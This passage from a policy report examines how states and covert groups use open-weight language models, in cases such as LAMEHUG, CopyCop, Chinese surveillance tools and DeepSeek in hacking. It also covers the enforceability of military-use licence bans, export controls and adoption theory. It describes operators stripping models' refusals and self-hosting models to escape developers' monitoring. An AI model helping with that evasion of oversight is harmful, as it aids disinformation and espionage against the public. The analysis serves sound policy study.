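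The attackers behind the LAMEHUG malware used Qwen through Hugging Face, which runs models on its own computers as well as distributing them. They did not retrain the model or run it themselves. The malware used about 270 of the access codes that Hugging Face issues to account holders, according to a report by the security firm Cato Networks, copied in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face could have cut the malware off from the model by cancelling those codes. Google has found other malware that queries its closed Gemini model in much the same way, so LAMEHUG is weak evidence about the effects of publishing weights.

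### CopyCop's false news sites

CopyCop is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 new sites between January and September 2025. The company considers it "very likely" that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs them with support from the GRU and a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

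The U.S. government, however, presents the GRU's role as fact. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* states that the GRU paid the institute to build and maintain its own AI server and contributed to the rent of the apartment that housed it. The institute wanted its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. The notice doesn't give its evidence, but other findings support its account. Recorded Future found a login page for self-hosted models on a site linked to Dougan, and Dougan showed a French television crew a program that used software for running models locally.

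It is less clear which model the server ran. Dougan had spoken of an "uncensored" Llama, and one CopyCop article included stray model output giving a knowledge cut-off of January 2023. Recorded Future judged the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to be the closest match and named its two most popular uncensored versions as the likely candidates. This is an informed guess, because models often get their own cut-off dates wrong and popularity is weak evidence of which version Dougan chose.

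If the guess is right, other people had already done the retraining. Dougan wanted to go further. He told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on. Recorded Future reports the request but no finished model.

The model's task was to rewrite articles from real news outlets. CopyCop produced more than 19,000 articles a month in spring 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. If each article was 1,000 tokens long, a machine generating 50 tokens a second could produce a month's output of 19 million tokens in under five days, so the whole network could run on modest hardware.

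Many of the articles contained careless mistakes. Some ended with the model's comments on its rewriting, and others included complaints that the instructions were unclear. Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. FitzGerald and colleagues saw a similar loss when they removed nearly all refusals from a military model. But a model this small makes such mistakes even with its refusals intact. An editor who read the articles before publication would have caught them.

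Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact "significant". It uses the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from one to six by how far they spread, and finds that CopyCop's stories routinely reach category three (several social media platforms) or four (mainstream media). These ratings are for invented scandals, with forged documents and faked videos, that the institute or Dougan probably prepared and pro-Russian influencers spread.

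The rewritten articles mainly make each site look like a working newspaper until its operators use it to publish a false story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or appeared on social media. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that the network's new AI-written articles had received "little to no amplification". The model made this cover easy to produce and probably helped CopyCop add languages such as Turkish and Swahili, but there is no evidence that it increased the network's audience.

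### Chinese monitoring and harassment

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users wrote in Chinese and worked Chinese office hours, and OpenAI concluded that they "likely originated in China". They had ChatGPT correct code and draft sales material for a tool that would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls for human rights protests. The tool would report what it found to the Chinese authorities.

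The tool's code most often specified a local installation of Llama 3.1 8B as the model that would analyse the posts. ChatGPT did not run the tool. "Llama 3.1 8B" is the name of Meta's ordinary release, and OpenAI mentions no retraining.

The only evidence that a state used the tool is the users' own claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. People selling a surveillance tool have a reason to exaggerate who uses it. OpenAI could not verify the claims and doesn't know whether anyone ever ran the code. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, Meta did not confirm that its model was involved. The case therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale of evidence, beside patents, although news reports often describe the tool as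 a working system.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. OpenAI then found accounts posting similar hashtags and memes, according to Taiwan News.

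The status reports describe a much larger effort to silence critics of the government in China and abroad, which the user called "cyber special operations". They mention hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally installed AI models, most of them Chinese. HEAL Security says these models included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and were used for monitoring, profiling people and writing content. Chinese police forces were already trying DeepSeek for ordinary paperwork, so they would have had access to the model.

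According to CyberScoop, the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign against Takaichi, but nobody has identified it. Officials writing to their superiors may also overstate what they have done. The hashtags confirm that a campaign took place, but not that the posts persuaded anyone. Still, ChatGPT's refusal seems to have done little to hinder the group.

### DeepSeek in hacking campaigns

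In August 2026, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said it had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes three groups.

| Group | What the model did | Was it DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | Wrote code to exploit software flaws | Yes |
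| Huapi | Helped attack a Taiwanese company's email system | Likely, though TeamT5 could establish only that the model was Chinese |
| Teleboyi | Collected 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a company's domains | Yes |

Scripts and logs are better evidence than a sales pitch because the hackers produced them while working. TeamT5 does not mention retraining, though it says hackers like DeepSeek partly because they can customise it.

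TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. This is the only numerical effect in any of these cases, and it doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because the groups may have hired more people over the same period or TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them. The figure also doesn't separate DeepSeek from the other models the groups used.

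In another Taiwanese case, it is unclear whether the attackers used an open-weight model. In July 2026 intruders used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 government systems, break into at least 85 accounts and copy more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Israeli firm Dream, which investigated the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls the attack "fully open source", but that describes the published software that coordinated the agents, which can usually work with a closed model too.

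### Why covert users run their own models

An influence operation that depends on ChatGPT can lose its account at any time, and OpenAI can read the operators' prompts. Running a downloaded model removes both risks.

This protection comes from where the model runs, and publishing the weights only makes it possible.

| Where the model runs | Who outside can read the requests | Who outside can cut the user off | Example |
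|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer | The developer | Chinese police user with ChatGPT |
| A hosting company's service | The host | The host | LAMEHUG with Qwen |
| The user's own machine | Nobody | Nobody, without reaching the machine itself | CopyCop with Llama |

DeepSeek complicates the first row because it both publishes its weights and runs an online service. The Bloomberg story doesn't specify which of the two the Chinese hackers used, and the difference may matter little to them. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse of their models the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. A hacker working for Beijing has no obvious reason to fear logs kept by DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, though a Russian or Iranian service might.

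### State-linked groups still use closed models

Many state-linked groups still use American closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes Chinese and North Korean groups that used such models to look for software flaws. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts. A Chinese group used Gemini to help build software that probably manages a network that hides the origin of its attacks.

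In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Its September 2026 report includes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). Even TeamT5's account of DeepSeek includes a group that used Claude inside a Taiwanese technology company's network after posing as an engineer running a security test.

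Hackers probably seek out Western models because they are better. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says these models are "highly sought-after" but harder to misuse because of their stricter safeguards. Google found Chinese state-linked groups trying out tools to register accounts in bulk or share them, so that they could use the best models anonymously. They would hardly go to that trouble if a free model worked as well. Cost also matters. TeamT5 has not seen hackers use Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thinks it is too expensive for them to run.

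Many users combine open-weight models with hosted ones such as ChatGPT. The sellers of the Chinese monitoring tool planned to analyse posts with a local Llama model and asked ChatGPT to fix the code. The police user had ChatGPT polish reports about work that other models had done. A covert operation can process sensitive material on a local model and use a more capable hosted model for questions that look harmless.

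Neither kind of model has made a dramatic difference to propaganda so far. Google found in May 2026 that none of the attempts it saw had given influence operations "breakthrough capabilities". This fits Recorded Future's findings on CopyCop's rewritten articles.

### What threat reports can't see

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a private server. Published cases therefore overstate the share of covert work that goes through closed services, and no one knows by how much.

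Outsiders learned of local use in these cases mostly because the operators were careless. OpenAI learned of both Chinese operations because the users brought their code and reports to ChatGPT. CopyCop published its model's mistakes, and Dougan discussed the system in public. An operator who wrote code without help, proofread the articles and avoided interviews would have left much less for outsiders to find. The known cases are probably the clumsier ones, so they are a poor guide to what a competent service can do with the same weights.

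The organisations that publish these reports have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with open-weight developers, and TeamT5 and Recorded Future sell protection against the threats they describe. This is a reason to look closely at their evidence, but not to dismiss it. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish embarrassing cases involving their own products, and OpenAI said it could not see whether the Llama-based tool had ever run.

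OpenAI suggests that operators of open-source models could help assess the tool's impact. A hosting company such as Hugging Face could do so in a case like LAMEHUG, but if the model runs on a server in a Moscow apartment, the operator is the suspect and is unlikely to help.

Investigators can still study the traces an operation leaves on its victims' computers, but these may also become less informative. Investigators often recognise a group by its programmers' habits. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, and expects this use of AI to make it much harder to tell which attacks come from the same group.

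## Licence bans on military use and whether they can be enforced

ChatBIT's developers, the US Army's TRACLM team and the people behind CopyCop all seem to have used Meta's Llama in ways that its licence forbids. There is no public record of Meta suing any of them, and a lawsuit would have faced obstacles at almost every stage. Most developers other than Meta have dropped their bans on military use or never had them.

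### What Meta forbids

The licence for an open-weight model grants permission to copy, change and share the weights. Some developers attach an *acceptable use policy*, a list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits helping with activities that carry a risk of death or injury, including those related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also prohibits promoting disinformation, which covers CopyCop. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the military clause and adds a ban on removing the model's safety measures. An army that trained Llama 4 to stop refusing questions would violate both clauses.

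Meta's military clause can be read strictly, as treating all military use as dangerous and banning it, or leniently, as banning only military uses that are dangerous. An assistant for mechanics who repair armoured vehicles would be banned on the strict reading but probably allowed on the lenient one, since explaining why a transmission overheats hardly puts anyone's life at risk. Meta seems to prefer the strict reading, because it later made an exception for work as harmless as summarising aircraft maintenance documents.

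### The exception for the United States and its allies

Meta announced that exception on 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. Meta had probably planned the announcement before the Reuters report, even though the timing looks like damage control, because few companies could recruit fourteen partners over a weekend.

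Some of the permitted work was close to combat. Scale AI was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, while Oracle was building a tool for aircraft maintenance documents. Clegg described such uses as "responsible and ethical".

A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access to Llama. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union in September 2025. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, also mentioned a pilot project with a US Army support command to speed up routine repairs.

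NATO staff may use Llama, but the 2025 list omits the national forces of 26 of the alliance's 32 members, including Poland, as well as Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government", which ties a private licence quite closely to American foreign policy.

Meta made these exceptions by announcement, and the Llama 3 policy on its website still contains the ban without mentioning them. An agency in a country outside the list can ask for permission, and Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it will consider such requests case by case. According to the same page, Meta's terms don't license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. A Polish arms maker that wanted to build on Llama 4 would presumably need permission both for military use and as an EU company.

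Meta has since released a model whose licence does not ban military use. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the company published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model meant for local use, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. *Meta AI*, a page from the model-hosting company Baseten, mentions a usage policy as well. In October Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new licence of its own. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the commercial terms as "limited" and does not mention military use.

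### What other developers allow

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that do not restrict what a model is used for. If a developer releases a model under either one and adds no restrictions of its own, any army may use it.

| Model | Licence | Military use | Other terms that could affect an army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 4 | Meta's own | Banned, with exceptions for the United States and named allies | Llama 4 users may not remove safety measures |
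| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | None |
| DeepSeek models up to the original V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek's own | Banned "in any way" | The ban carries over to adapted versions |
| DeepSeek R1 and later main models | MIT | Not mentioned | None |
| Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | None |
| Mistral models under its non-production licence | Mistral's own | Not mentioned | Live use requires a separate licence |
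| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy | Not mentioned | Users must obey applicable law |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own | Not mentioned, though the terms ban dangerous or illegal activities | Google reserves the right to restrict use |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned | None |
| Nemotron | Nvidia's own | Not mentioned | Earlier versions of the licence end if a user removes safety guardrails without comparable replacements |

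Mistral's restrictions are commercial. IntuitionLabs notes that a business of any size needs a separate agreement to supply a model covered by the non-production licence. A contractor adapting such a model for the French army would have to pay Mistral, but would not have to justify the military purpose.

DeepSeek switched to a standard licence with R1, weeks before the PLA began asking for its models by name. The company probably wasn't thinking of the PLA, since a standard licence makes a model more attractive to every user, but PLA buyers who chose R1 did not violate its licence.

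Some earlier Chinese users may have broken DeepSeek's terms. The data company TRS, which has defence customers, says it based its Tuotian model on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, when DeepSeek's models still carried a ban on military use. Norinco's P60 vehicle may have used the original DeepSeek V3, which also carried the ban. Either company could have had separate permission, and DeepSeek has not publicly objected.

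The PLA laboratory that wanted chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" would have broken Meta's ban on military use by running it, even though the model has a Chinese name. DeepSeek almost certainly made the model by retraining Meta's Llama, and anyone who distributes a modified Llama has to pass on Meta's licence with it.

### A claim against ChatBIT's makers

To sue over ChatBIT, the Chinese chatbot for military questions, Meta would first have had to learn that the project existed. Meta confirms in its FAQ that it can't see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it, so it depends on outsiders to report violations, and its use policy gives an email address for this. According to GZERO Media, ChatBIT's developers published their paper in June 2024, and Reuters reported on it on 1 November. If the developers had published nothing, Meta might never have found out about the project.

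The paper names "LLaMA-13B", so it would also have been Meta's best proof of which model the team used. Technical proof would require a copy of ChatBIT, whose frozen original weights would exactly match Meta's if the team used low-rank adaptation. A court in California could hardly make a Chinese military academy hand over a copy, and China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval.

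Meta would also have to show that the developers had agreed to its terms. If one of the universities applied for LLaMA in the normal way, somebody there accepted a research licence that banned military use. That person may not have had the authority to bind the Academy of Military Sciences, where two of the authors worked. If the team downloaded a leaked copy, perhaps nobody accepted any terms.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* is written to take effect as soon as a person accepts it or gets access to the model. American courts readily enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms the user never saw. Copies that pass through several hands often lose their licence documents and notices. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a finding that the model's attribution notice reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases.

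Meta could also claim that the team infringed its copyright. This claim doesn't require a contract, so it would work even against someone with a leaked copy, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. No American court appears to have decided the question.

The argument against copyright in model weights is that a training program calculates them, and no person chooses any of the billions of numbers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The cost of training doesn't earn copyright either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort alone is not enough. The argument for copyright is that people design the model, select its training text and decide how to train it, much as a photographer arranges a scene and lets the camera record it. Meta could make a respectable argument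 on this basis, but a photographer can foresee the picture far better than a developer can foresee the weights.

Even if copyright protects model weights, breaking their licence doesn't always infringe that copyright. Meta grants its permission "Subject to your compliance with this Agreement", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. That suggests a user who breaks a rule loses the permission. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that customers who broke a game's ban on automated players had breached their contract without infringing copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying. ChatBIT's makers could argue that Meta lets almost anyone make altered copies of Llama and objects only to the purpose of ChatBIT's copy. Meta would reply that fine-tuning itself creates an altered copy, which they no longer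 had permission to make.

American copyright law also may not apply, because it generally doesn't cover copying that happens entirely abroad, and the team presumably trained ChatBIT in China. Meta could sue there under Chinese law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used the law against unfair competition to protect the structure and parameters of an image model belonging to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. But that case involved two commercial rivals, and Meta would have to persuade a Chinese court to apply the same reasoning to Chinese army researchers who were not selling anything.

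An American court might lack jurisdiction over the defendants, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes foreign states and their agencies immune from most lawsuits. The main exception covers commercial activity, and the Supreme Court decides whether an act is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Meta could argue that accepting a software licence is commercial because any company might do it, even though the purpose here was military. Meta would still have to connect the dispute to the United States, for example by showing that it had a direct effect there. China could also refuse to deliver the court papers if it considered them a threat to its sovereignty or security.

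Even if Meta won, perhaps by default judgment, it would struggle to show that it had lost money, because it gave the model away. Its later licences require users who break the terms to delete the model and stop using it, but nobody could check whether the academy had done so. American law also protects a foreign state's military property from seizure to pay a judgment. The developers could switch to Qwen, whose licence does not ban military use.

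### The record of enforcement

No developer appears to have sued anyone for breaking a ban on military use. The closest example is from March 2023, when Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted leaked LLaMA weights or a program for downloading them. Websites usually remove material after such a notice without waiting for a court ruling, so the notices did not test whether Meta owned a copyright. They also did not stop the copies from spreading.

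Developers have not been very transparent about less formal enforcement either. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The survey also covered closed models, whose developers can at least suspend an account.

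### A claim against an American agency

Meta would have found it easier to start enforcing its licence against the US Army. The Army's model card for TRACLM version 2 lists the Llama 2 licence, so Meta would not have needed a journalist to find the project or an expert to identify the base model. An American court would also have had jurisdiction over the Army.

Even if Meta had won a copyright claim, the Army could have kept using TRACLM. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), copyright claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award only monetary damages, a much weaker remedy than in an ordinary copyright case.

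The amount might have been tiny, because a court would probably base the statute's "reasonable and entire compensation" on what the owner could have charged, and Meta charged nothing for Llama 2. The law also sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work, but a court might well treat the weights as one work. A contract claim might fail, because only authorised officials can bind the government, and an analyst who clicked "accept" might not have created a contract.

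The German software firm Bitmanagement sued because the US Navy had installed its 3D graphics program on hundreds of thousands of computers without the tool that was supposed to limit simultaneous users. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed that the Navy had infringed the firm's copyright by ignoring that condition. Bitmanagement eventually received about $154,000, far less than it had sought. The case is encouraging for Meta in one respect, because a court held a military to a condition on which the owner's permission depended. But Bitmanagement, unlike Meta, sold its software and had undisputed copyright in it.

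### Whom a ban can still bind

These obstacles matter less when the defendant has assets, customers and lawyers in the developer's country. Scale AI announced Defense Llama only once Meta had given permission, even though earlier versions of Llama had been available for well over a year. Scale may have had other reasons to wait, but a company that sells to the Pentagon can't easily build a product on a model it has no right to use. The Pentagon would ask for proof of that right, and competitors would readily point out that the company had none.

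Section 1498(b) weakens the threat somewhat because it protects contractors as well as agencies when they infringe copyright for the government with its authorisation or consent. It would probably not protect a contractor working on its own product before any agency has ordered it. Large firms such as Lockheed Martin also use Meta's models in other parts of their business and have reason to stay on good terms with Meta.

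Cloud hosts can also help enforce a ban. Meta lists seven services that run Muse Spark Open for customers, and it could refuse to work with one that knowingly served a banned user. A host can close a customer's account, as Hugging Face could have done with the accounts behind the LAMEHUG malware. Closing an account works only if the host notices what the customer is doing and the customer hasn't already downloaded the weights.

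A ban can also have an unintended effect on allied firms, by giving them a legal reason to choose Chinese models over American ones. Before September 2025, a South Korean arms maker had no general permission to use Llama for defence, while Qwen had no such restriction. Hanwha's SALUTE team chose Qwen in 2026, after Meta had lifted the ban for South Korea, so the licence probably didn't decide that choice. But a careful company in a country for which Meta hasn't lifted the ban, such as Poland, still has a legal reason to prefer Qwen.

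Some people defend the bans as statements of what a developer considers acceptable, whether or not a court would enforce them. Such a statement gave Meta a basis for calling the PLA's use of Llama "unauthorized", and it may discourage engineers or universities from joining a project. SALUTE's developers plan a list of prohibited uses for their own model, perhaps with the same hope. But since November 2024 Meta's clause has reflected a view about which armies should use Llama, not an objection to military AI, so a researcher in Beijing has little reason to treat it as a moral rule. Anthropic's contractual bans on two specific uses were a clearer statement of principle, because the company applied them to its own government.

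### American export rules

Export law carries stronger penalties than a licence, including prison, but American export rules largely don't cover published weights. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, don't apply to software or technology that its owner has made public without restricting its further spread. A developer that publishes a model's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download therefore needs no export permit, even if the Chinese military downloads them.

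The more widely a company shares a model, the less US export law restricts who gets it, and ChatBIT's case is an example. The Beijing Institute of Technology has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since December 2020, so American companies need a permit to send it anything the regulations cover. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, which arguably means that it had not published the model. If so, sending the weights to the university would have required a permit. Llama 2 was open to nearly everyone, so the university could have downloaded it without Meta breaching export law.

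In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required permits to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost no model had used that many at the time. The rule exempted all published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

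American law still limits what people can do with a published model. Export regulations restrict the help Americans can give Chinese military intelligence, even when the technology itself is not controlled, so a Meta engineer would need a permit to install Llama for a PLA intelligence unit. A company that fine-tunes a model on controlled missile designs can't freely share the result. Neither rule affects a foreign army that adapts a model itself using its own documents.

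Congress could try to require permission before anyone publishes a powerful model, but opponents would probably challenge such a law as a restriction on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, which nobody can read, but it would be enough to keep the law in court for years.

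### China's draft controls of October 2026

China has moved closer to controlling publication. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would require permission. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. Under these rules a Chinese contractor could not sell abroad a system built for the PLA, but the rules would not limit what the PLA may adapt.

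AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules cover installing restricted models overseas, but not using them through an API. A foreign customer could therefore still query a model hosted in China whose weights the developer is not allowed to export. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

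The exemption reflects Beijing's inability to recall Qwen3 or R1. The provision for open-source exports may have more effect on future models. If Alibaba needs permission to publish a model that contains restricted technology, officials can delay or refuse the release before anyone abroad has a copy. How often they would do so depends on the final text and how they apply it. China benefits when foreign developers build on its models, so it has a reason to approve most releases.

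EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the ministries published the draft. In July, the research firm Trivium China had discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls. Officially, the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

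Trivium China also describes moves in Washington to limit Chinese models' entry into the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes such limits and wants the government to remove obstacles for American open models instead. Import limits could keep Qwen off American military systems, but they would not stop the PLA or anyone else outside the United States from using Llama.

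### Delaying or withholding the weights

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, armies can't download the model, so the developer doesn't have to find a violator, prove a breach or collect damages from a foreign army. Meta published Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, private. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company cited security and performance.

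A developer can also release a model in stages. It might first offer the model as an online service, watch how people misuse it, and fix the problems it finds, then publish the weights with better safeguards some months later. The delay also gives the developer's own government time to prepare for what other countries will do with the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it and tested it against the release thresholds in its own safety framework. Those thresholds concern the most severe risks and would probably not stop a release just because soldiers might use the model to plan supplies.

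Giving the weights only to approved applicants is riskier. Meta tried this with the first LLaMA, but one leak made the weights available to people it hadn't approved. The approach may work better for a specialised model such as SALUTE, which fewer people want, but every approved copy could leak.

A developer can also publish a smaller model and keep the larger one private, as Meta did when it distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse models. This limits how capable an adapted version can become, but not what subjects it can learn, as SALUTE showed with a small Alibaba model.

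All of these methods affect friendly and hostile users alike, including the allied mechanic whom Meta's exceptions were meant to help. A developer can reduce the effect on friendly users by negotiating private installations, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but then the army depends on the developer again. Withholding a model works only until someone else publishes an equivalent. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so an army that couldn't get Muse Wonder might not have to wait long for something similar.

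## Whether open release spreads power or speeds up states

A published model can reach a rival army, a criminal gang and an allied workshop on the same day. The common claim that open release "diffuses" power may refer to any of three shifts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Power moves | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| From leading states to other states | Armed forces outside the leading AI powers put adapted models into regular service, and the gap between them and the leaders narrows |
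| From states to non-state groups | A criminal or armed group with no government behind it uses downloaded weights to do something it couldn't do before, with results outsiders can measure |
| From AI companies to the states that use their models | A government ignores a developer's wishes, or gets better terms, because it holds the weights |

Open release might also leave the balance of power roughly unchanged and only let states adopt AI sooner. To tell which effect it has, one has to ask what each user would have done if nobody had published the weights.

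### What open release saved each user

| Case | Origin of the weights | Who adapted or used them | What else they had to supply | Highest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Meta, United States | Chinese universities and a military academy | About 100,000 dialogue records | Research paper |
| SALUTE | Alibaba, China | South Korean universities and Hanwha Systems | 8,119 cleaned documents and 255,000 question-and-answer pairs | Research paper |
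| PLA purchases of DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | PLA units and their contractors | Servers, installation and other software | Signed contracts, with reported use in hospitals |
| TRACLM | American, French and Chinese developers | US Army analysts | Army publications, chips and tests | Research model |
| EdgeRunner 20B | OpenAI, United States | EdgeRunner AI | 1.6 million training records | Research model from a firm with military contracts |
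| CamoGPT | Meta, Google and Mistral, among others | A US Army AI centre | Secure hosting and an interface | Regular use by soldiers |
| GenIAl.intradef | Probably Mistral, France | The French ministry's AI agency | Computers, a network and the ministry's vocabulary | Approved system |
| LAMEHUG | Alibaba, China | Hackers whom Ukraine linked to Russian military intelligence | Malware and a hijacked email account | Use in an operation |
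| CopyCop | Probably Meta, United States | A network run from Moscow | A server, hundreds of websites and friendly influencers | Use in an operation |

All of them avoided the cost of the original training. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, one of its largest models, on 36 trillion tokens of text, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China. SALUTE's developers started from a much smaller model in the same family and added 107 million tokens of military text, about 1/340,000 of that amount.

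But most of these users could have got a model some other way. Hanwha's partner Naver Cloud develops its own models, and France has an agreement with Mistral that could cover unpublished ones. The PLA could have bought models directly from Chinese developers, so published weights mainly saved it time and negotiation. Without open release, the PLA would probably have signed fewer, larger contracts somewhat later.

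The US Army's analysts had the fewest alternatives to a published model. By October 2022 they were running one on classified networks, more than a year before American defence agencies began using Claude. Their small office could hardly have persuaded a leading developer to install a closed model for it. But for the Army as a whole, the gain was an early start, because the Pentagon later bought closed models for nearly everyone.

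Open models helped covert users more by reducing their risk than by giving them technology they lacked. LAMEHUG's developers could probably have used a closed model, as other malware writers have. CopyCop's operators could have used a hosted service until it closed their accounts, or hired writers. At 15 minutes an article, rewriting 19,000 articles a month would take about 30 full-time writers, which an intelligence service could afford but might prefer not to pay for.

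On this evidence, open release has mostly sped up states that would have obtained language models anyway. However, the table is a biased sample because it covers countries whose documents researchers read closely. Armies in poorer countries would have had the most to gain from open release, but one that downloaded Qwen might leave no public trace.

### Horowitz on money and organisation

Political scientists have long asked why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting quickly and others never do. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applies his adoption capacity theory to AI. According to the theory, how quickly an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

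The money needed to adopt a military technology depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology has civilian buyers, because commercial technology usually spreads faster. Organisational change is hardest when it threatens what a force considers its main task, or the status of its leaders. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its leaders were committed to battleships and thought of carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

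Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, programs that each do one task, so applying the theory to language models takes some extrapolation. But his point about hardware fits them well. Training an algorithm takes expensive hardware, while running the finished one takes far less. He thought that if training stayed too expensive for most countries, AI could help the rich get richer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other countries can run the model without paying to train it.

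He describes two possible futures. If military uses of AI resemble commercial ones, the technology spreads quickly and the gap between armed forces narrows. Early adopters keep their lead if the most important military uses have no commercial counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed.

The theory implies that money should not be much of an obstacle when the main component is free. Armed forces should resist uses that threaten jobs or ranks and quickly adopt the rest. Horowitz gives Project Maven as an easy case, because a program that sorts drone video doesn't threaten anyone important. The remaining differences between armies should come from organisation, as they did in the mid-nineteenth century, when every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph but Prussia was the first to combine them well.

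### Ding and Dafoe's reply

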